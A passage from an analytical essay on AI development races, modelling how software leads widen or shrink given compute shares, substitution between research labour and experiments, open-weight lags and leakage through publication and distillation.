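They also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Strong feedback in narrow capabilities could give a company much better research software without an equal lead in commercial or military capabilities. Measuring r on training efficiency would not distinguish narrow feedback from broad feedback.

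### Where the estimates fall on the widening threshold

This calculation uses the two-project model with λ at 0.6 and leaks that alone would halve the gap every year. At today's two software doublings a year, a project's small lead over an equally equipped rival widens only if r exceeds 6, which is above every range in the next table. The threshold falls to 1.7 at four doublings a year and 1.26 at eight. If experiments make up half of the research input and compute is fixed, the threshold at eight doublings rises to 1.7.

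The table shows how much of each published range lies above these values. It assumes a log-uniform distribution over each range.

| Range for r | Above 1 | Above 1.26 | Above 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (Forethought, before the cut for fixed chips) | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| 0.5 to 2 (Forethought, after the cut) | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden's simulations) | 58% | 48% | 34% |

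Allowing for fixed chips changes these shares more than choosing between the last two ranges does. It has a similar effect on the original data, where halving r for image recognition lowers the probability that r exceeds 1 from about 85% to about 15%, and cutting r to a third lowers it to below 5%.

The r needed for a lead to widen also depends on λ. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess, a lead at eight doublings a year widens only if r exceeds about 1.5, and a lead at two doublings a year doesn't widen at any value of r.

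An r below 1 still allows a temporary lead. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes a month, and each doubling after that takes 35% longer than the one before. The leader's software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. An equally equipped rival that automated six months later would start more than tenfold behind but be only about threefold behind after its first six months, even if nothing leaked.

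## Follower compute share and whether research labour can replace compute

Few real followers have as much compute as the leader. Having less limits both the number of automated researchers they can run and the number of experiments they can use to test those researchers' ideas. A follower with a fifth of the leader's research compute can run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments, even if its software is just as good.

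A follower with a fifth of the leader's researchers and a fifth of its experiments has a fifth of its research input, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ), so the two shortfalls don't multiply each other. The elasticity starts to matter once the leader has better software, which lets each chip run more researchers but may not allow more experiments per chip. If experiments per chip don't increase, the value of the extra researchers depends on how well they can replace experiments.

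### How labour and experiments combine

Economists often describe two partly interchangeable inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

F = [γ · E^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is research input, E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or automated), and γ is the weight of experiments. Suppose γ is one half, automation multiplies labour by 100, and experiment compute stays the same.

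| σ | Research input after a hundredfold increase in labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| close to 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is above 1, research labour and compute are substitutes, so having many researchers can make up for running few experiments, for instance because they design them better or drop the unpromising ones. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers end up waiting for results.

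Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case in the third row, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The essay quotes Epoch AI's admission that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. Sceptics had borrowed values from other industries, such as manufacturing.

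The ceiling also depends on the starting point. Someone applying the same formula in a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher would conclude, implausibly, that no number of brilliant colleagues could speed up the work more than 30-fold. The formula measures the ceiling from a laboratory's current mix of labour and compute, so if labour is the scarcer input today, the true ceiling is higher. Forethought's essay concludes that labour probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than inputs replace each other elsewhere, and that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software explosion until its late stages.

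### Followers with half, a fifth and a tenth of the compute

In the two-project model, research labour is the only input, which amounts to strong substitution. Under strong complementarity, only experiment compute counts, so the leader's better software brings it no extra research. The software gap's only remaining effect is that the leader faces harder problems, so the follower's pace relative to the leader's changes from c^λ · e^(−(λ−β)x) to c^λ · e^(βx), where x is again the logarithm of the gap.

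The table shows the resting gap and the clock-time lead for λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, eight software doublings a year, and leaks that alone would halve the gap each year. In the middle column, σ = 1 and labour and experiments have equal weight.

| Follower's compute share | Labour replaces experiments (σ far above 1) | σ = 1 | Experiments limit research (σ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 times, 10 months | 3.5 times, 3 months | 1.9 times, 1 month |
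| 20% | 650 times, 14 months | 16 times, 6 months | 4.6 times, 3 months |
| 10% | 1,200 times, 15 months | 43 times, 8 months | 8.5 times, 5 months |

Moving from the left column to the right shrinks the lead far more than raising the follower's compute share from 10% to 50%. In the right column, the lead tracks the compute ratio. Without leaks, the software gap would settle at the compute ratio raised to the power r, which is 2.3, 6.9 and 16 times for the three followers. If two projects had equal compute, any software lead would fade even without leaks.

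The right column also favours the leader by assuming that automation has quadrupled the pace of research. If experiments limit everyone, more AI labour can't produce that speedup. At today's two doublings a year, the three gaps would be factors of 1.5, 2.3 and 3.1.

### What laboratories' spending implies about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from AI laboratories. They inferred how easily compute and researchers can replace each other from how laboratories change their mix of the two when relative prices change. If compute became half as expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory with σ = 2.58 would use about six times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0 would keep the ratio unchanged.

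The dataset has 27 yearly observations from OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Headcounts came from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Research compute was assumed to be one third of Epoch's estimate of each laboratory's training compute.

The baseline compares compute per researcher with relative prices. Compute became much cheaper and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, which gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34) and implies that labour can readily replace compute.

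The alternative measure of experiments is the number of training runs near the size of the best models that a laboratory could afford. Models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. This version gives σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra frontier experiments.

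Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ, which Whitfill and Wu note should not have happened if the baseline were right. This is some reason to prefer the alternative, but the alternative has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every firm and year, so the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure, never varies in their data. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

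The ratio is in doubt. It came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The method also values OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at roughly $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion. This understatement would bias σ only if it changed over time.

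Restricting the sample to 2020 onwards lowers the baseline estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the data since then can't exclude a value below 1. All the estimates are based on data about human staff. Laboratories could hire more people, but not people who think 30 times as fast, so the data can't show whether faster thinking replaces experiments better than more staff would.

### Software that makes experiments cheaper

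In Whitfill and Wu's theory, whether a software explosion can happen depends largely on σ. They argue that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances, in which case human researchers alone could set one off. They find this implausible.

Readers of the study objected to the argument's assumption that better software leaves the supply of experiments unchanged. Suppose a new algorithm halves the calculations needed both to run an AI researcher and to train a test model. The same chips then support twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so research input doubles whatever σ is. As before, progress accelerates if r is above 1. In a race, the leader's better software multiplies both of its inputs, so the left column of the table applies even at σ = 0.

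Whitfill accepted this point and worked out what happens when the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates. With σ below 1, the slower one determines the overall pace, and in practice acceleration needs returns above 1 for both. The returns might well differ, because running AI researchers mostly means using trained models, while experiments mostly involve training new ones.

The correction also affects the baseline estimate. If algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs every eight months, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than chip prices, and laboratories responded less strongly to each drop in price than the regression implies. This adjustment lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar after a change in compute prices that also gives 0.89, but that change moves σ from above 1 to below it.

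More efficient training would not let a project run more experiments if those experiments must grow with the largest models. When training becomes twice as efficient, developers usually train models with twice the effective compute, so the number of frontier experiments per chip stays the same. A project could instead keep its models at a fixed size and use the compute it saves to run more experiments, at least for a while.

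Under that version, a follower's algorithms need not fall behind the leader's, but its models will be smaller. Suppose the leader has four units of compute and uses one for experiments and three for training. A follower with two units can use half a unit for experiments and one and a half for training. It can then run as many experiments as the leader, because each only has to be near the size of its own, smaller best model. To match the leader's model size, it would need three units for training alone, which is more than it has. A follower with 3.2 units could match it, but would have only a fifth of the leader's experiment compute left.

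### Whether small experiments reveal the important algorithms

A follower that experiments on smaller models loses little if algorithms that work at small scale also work at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises work by a University of Chicago team that sorted past advances by whether they help at both scales. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today's models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, showed little benefit on the small models of 2019 and became important only when models grew.

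The team then added several of these algorithms to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the full model's size. They measured how much more compute the unimproved model would need to reach the same error. Three algorithms that work at any scale together gave the same improvement as about 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind current language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. He guesses that advances that need a lot of compute account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

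That percentage is based on very few cases, since nearly all the large-scale advances the team found were the transformer or its derivatives. The team classified advances partly from the literature and did not test each one at several sizes. They also left out improvements made after the main training run, which often involve smaller models.

Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at the size of the best models. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI compute. He thinks experiments of this size are enough to identify algorithms that work well at scale.

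His reply favours followers more than he suggests. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 174,000 H100-equivalents. Using all of them, it could run 174 experiments of 1,000 chips each at once, while OpenAI could run about 1,740. The follower would be short of experiments, but each one could be large enough. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and on weaker chips. Josephson notes, however, that DeepSeek's most valuable algorithms work best at scale.

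If a discovery requires an experiment at a fixed large scale, the follower's delay depends on how fast its compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, a follower with half the leader's compute reaches the leader's present scale in 6 months, one with a fifth in 14 months, and one with a tenth in 20 months. A follower with a fixed stock of chips can run the same experiment only if better software reduces the compute it needs.

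### How much compute real followers have

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may have used the most.

These totals include the compute used to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. SpaceXAI's total compute was 35% of OpenAI's, but if it had devoted 80% of its chips to research, its research compute would have been 56% of OpenAI's.

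Compute shares can also change when one lab rents from another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. On the 2025 figures, Colossus 1 alone would lift Anthropic from 68% to about 85% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, so everyone else combined had about six to nine times as much as OpenAI.

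China's share of the American total depends on what one counts.

- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States at about 75% of the performance in its dataset and China at 15%, a ratio of 20%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Five American companies owned over 70%.
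- Customs records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises, show 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 14%.
- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power, which makes China's share about 6%.

The next table applies the two-project model to these followers, with the same assumptions as before. It uses total compute in place of research compute.

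| Follower and leader | Compute share | Software gap if labour replaces experiments | Software gap if experiments limit research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 91% | 4.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 68% | 36 times | 1.4 times |
| Meta and OpenAI | 57% | 76 times | 1.7 times |
| SpaceXAI and OpenAI | 35% | 270 times | 2.7 times |
| China and the United States, customs records | 14% | 930 times | 6 times |
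| China and the United States, 16-fold ratio | 6% | 1,500 times | 13 times |

Among the American companies, a large software lead emerges only if research labour can easily replace compute. If experiments limit research, every company in the table stays within a factor of three of OpenAI. China trails noticeably in both columns, but a few months of fast progress could close the gap in the right-hand column.

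The national rows treat each country's compute as a single pool, which it is not in either country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This puts the total at about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. A single Chinese national project could have matched the largest American company, but if six Chinese firms had split that compute equally, each would have had about a fifth as much as OpenAI.

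Measuring compute in H100-equivalents also hides the difference between capacity for running AI researchers and capacity for experiments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the measure counts only peak calculations per second. It therefore undervalues chips such as Nvidia's H20, which do fewer calculations per second but run trained models well. A Chinese laboratory with many H20s would have a larger share of the leader's capacity to run AI researchers than of its capacity for experiments. If σ is low, the smaller share would limit the laboratory's progress.

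The gap in chips seems likely to widen. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. The report also says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute output in 2026, and a shortage of advanced memory limits its production. Epoch AI expects that figure to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy the memory abroad.

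*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress analysis which found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself put American models about 13 months ahead. At today's research speed, the two-project model gives a lead of 11 months for that ratio if experiments limit research and about 14 if labour replaces them. The Institute's figure falls between these results, so it can't settle the value of σ. It also leaves out distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones. The Institute thinks distillation recovers about half of the lead.

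## Measured catch-up between leaders and followers

The Institute for Progress worked out its 13-month American lead from chips alone. A lag can be measured more directly from test scores, by finding how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's newest one. Most such measurements compare closed models, which developers run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release most of the strongest open-weight models, so the open-weight lag is also a rough guide to how far China trails.

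### How far behind the open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average at four months for January to late May 2026.

For each day, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled test results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag from four months to six. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The estimated lag therefore ranges from four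 to about eight months, depending on the method.

Epoch warns that even this estimate may understate the gap, because closed laboratories don't always release their best models and the index covers only models with enough public test results. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more for the public ones. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' bugs can lower the scores.

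*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

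AISI is less confident in the simulated-attack results because it has few such tests, and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly by not optimising their setup. It also warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on writing exploits, The Decoder reports.

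| Measurement | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch, furniture-assembly reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
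| Epoch, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's page of collected findings, *Open-weight models*. All these lags are measured from an open model back to the earlier closed model it matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the limitation of this method using another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60 by then, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

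### The gap between the closed laboratories

The leading closed laboratories are closer to one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, late 2025) describes the statistical method behind Epoch's index. The ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the index's scale. The frontier was advancing 0.55 units a year, so the gap was equal to a little over four months of progress at that rate.

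At the end of May 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's best model at 159.4 points, Google's at 156.6, Anthropic's at 156.2 and Meta's at 155.1. The gap between OpenAI and Meta equals about four months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order is doubtful. Leads have also become shorter. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has held it for much more than three months.

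A single score hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall score predicted, and worse on a test with images. A laboratory that leads in coding might gain more from automated research than the index suggests. The index can also miss unreleased models. Epoch's May figure for Anthropic comes from Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had already given selected partners access to Mythos Preview.

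### Why catching up costs less than leading

A follower catches up partly because reproducing a given capability takes less compute over time. Estimates of how fast this happens differ by more than a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree. Epoch found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices implied a threefold improvement a year.

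Newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They credited the rest of the frontier's improvement to better algorithms and data, and estimated this gain at sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families. The two older ones give estimates of four- to fivefold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. A later Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

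The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels, the paper finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. MIRI's overall judgement is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

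This method is unreliable when a level has few models. One level in MIRI's data implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. Similarly, in Epoch's database, DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier, with an estimated eighth of the compute. A line through those two points gives an efficiency gain of several thousandfold a year, but the difference arose because the two companies trained their models differently. Critics suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models that used a lot of compute, had produced MIRI's result. Removing them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, so the estimate is imprecise but doesn't depend on those two.

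Much of the disagreement disappears once the frontier rate is separated from the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is how much more capable the best models would become each year on a fixed amount of compute. The catch-up rate is how fast the cost of matching an already reached capability falls. MIRI measured the catch-up rate and said so. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the frontier rate, so they excluded models trained by distillation.

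Catching up is easier because someone has already shown that the target is reachable, which spares the follower many failed experiments. The follower can also train its model to learn from the leader's, an option the leader did not have when it got there first. Epoch cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Test scores also overstate the ability of later models, because their developers had more time to tune them to the tests.

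In a race, the catch-up rate determines how soon a follower can match the leader's present capability. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need 25 months if the compute required fell threefold a year, 15 months if it fell sixfold, 10 if it fell 16-fold and 7 if it fell 60-fold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. That estimate is speculative, but the measured lags fit MIRI's range of 16- to 60-fold better than threefold or sixfold.

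The catch-up rate shouldn't be used to estimate the returns to software research (r), because it includes what followers got from leaders. This error could change a forecast substantially, because the outcome depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of draws overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24%. A forecaster who took MIRI's 60-fold figure for the leader's own pace would be counting leakage as feedback, which would make a single winner look more likely even though leakage helps followers.

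Some of Epoch's earlier frontier estimates have a related flaw, because they assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any moment. Whitfill objected that software quality differs between laboratories, and that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated. In the two-project model, Epoch's assumption amounts to setting the software gap to zero.

### How ideas reach the followers

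Some of the largest gains spread through publications. Epoch reports that most of the measured efficiency improvement between older and modern language models came from the move to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. Google researchers published both. A product can also reveal information without a paper. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests 4.3 months later.

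The effect of staff moves is much harder to measure, and no lag figure isolates it. If Whitfill is right that laboratories differ in the quality of their software, researchers changing jobs haven't been enough to eliminate those differences.

Open weights mainly spread progress among followers, since the leading closed companies keep their best weights private. They also help people who do no AI research, who can download a model some months behind the frontier and run it cheaply. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

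Distillation has the strongest evidence of a large effect, from cases such as DistilBERT, but there is less evidence about who uses it. OpenAI claims that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. A student model can learn from its teacher only what appears in the teacher's outputs. The Decoder's headline on Kimi K3 suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness at writing exploits. That would make sense if the American models available to the public refuse to write them.

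Stealing a model's weights would give a follower a finished system at once. The argument that such theft will matter is mostly conjecture about what spies will do as AI systems become more valuable. Davidson considers spying a minor way for followers to catch up in general, but allowed that AI might be an exception.

Whitfill describes a shortcut in which a follower uses the leader's latest model to train its own next one. The follower doesn't have to steal the model, but it does need access, which the leader can deny by keeping the model in-house. The leader loses less by doing this when nobody else has a model nearly as good. With several laboratories within about four months of each other, a leader that holds a model back for long loses customers to a competitor. The shortcut is therefore probably easiest to use when the race is close, and becomes harder to use as one laboratory pulls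 ahead.

### From a lag to a leakage rate

The measured lags make it possible to check the leakage rate (δ) in the two-project model. When the lag is stable, leakage exactly offsets the leader's faster research, which gives

δ = (1 − s) / T

where T is the lag in years and s is the pace of the follower's own research as a fraction of the leader's. With a four-month lag, T is one third. If the follower did no research of its own, everything it gained would have to come from leaks, and δ would be 3 a year, enough to halve the gap in under three months. If it did research as fast as the leader, δ would be zero, because two identical projects stay the same time apart without any leaks. A stable lag therefore gives a ceiling of 1/T for leakage and no floor. The open-weight lag has grown by about a month in nearly two years, which is too slow to change this much.

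Estimating a single value of δ requires assumptions about the follower. The next table assumes that the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute, that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and that software currently doubles twice a year. The follower's own research then runs at a little over a third of the leader's pace. The last two columns show where the lead would settle if research became four times as fast and δ stayed the same.

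| Lag today | Implied δ per year | Time for leaks alone to halve the gap | Resting software gap | Resting clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 | 4.4 months | 7.5 times | 4 months |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 7.5 months | 41 times | 8 months |
| 10 months | 0.8 | 10.5 months | 250 times | 12 months |

The 650-fold gap in the earlier worked example is based on the assumption that leaks halve the gap once a year. For the same follower, that rate implies a lag of 12 months today, which is longer than any of the measured lags. Taking the public four-month figure at face value gives a gap about ninety times smaller.

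The true lag could be longer or shorter than that figure. Private tests and unreleased models point to a longer lag. If the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases at once, a public lag of four months is really seven. But the gap in the forecasting model covers only software, and that gap may be shorter because test scores also reflect the leader's larger training runs. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with a fraction of the compute, so Moonshot was hardly behind in training efficiency. By that measure, leakage is stronger than the table implies.

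### Whether the lag would survive automation

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether copying speeds up when invention does. Recent progress allows a weak test, because Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress had roughly doubled in speed since April 2024. If leaks kept their old pace, the lag in months should have stayed the same while the gap in points grew. If copying sped up as much as frontier progress did, the gap in points should have stayed the same while the lag in months shrank.

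The lag Epoch measured grew from three months to four, which fits leakage at a constant or slower pace. But the gap in points grew only from about 7 to 8, which fits faster copying nearly as well. The first of Epoch's two periods also includes a year and a half of the faster progress, so neither figure could have changed much. In hacking, the lag AISI measured shrank even though the frontier was moving quickly. The speed-up itself is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues' method detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

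Keeping the best models secret would matter more than any of this. Every measured lag comes from a period when the leaders sold access to most of their best models, and distillation, imitation and Whitfill's shortcut all depend on that access. The next table starts from a four-month lag and the same follower with a fifth of the compute, and shows what happens if research becomes four times as fast and stays at that speed.

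| Leaks after the speed-up | Software gap after one year | Resting software gap | Resting clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as fast, like research | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1 month |
| Same pace as today | 6 times | 7.5 times | 4 months |
| Half of today's pace | 14 times | 84 times | 9.5 months |
| A quarter of today's pace | 29 times | 24,000 times | 22 months |

The resting gap in the last row would take many years to develop, and software would probably reach its limits first, so the one-year column is more useful. Leads in that column still range from negligible to 29-fold, even though all four rows start from the same measured lag.

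Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart as they happened, because they can date only the models a leader releases. A leader that kept its best systems to itself and sold weaker ones on a regular schedule could show a public lag of four months in every row.
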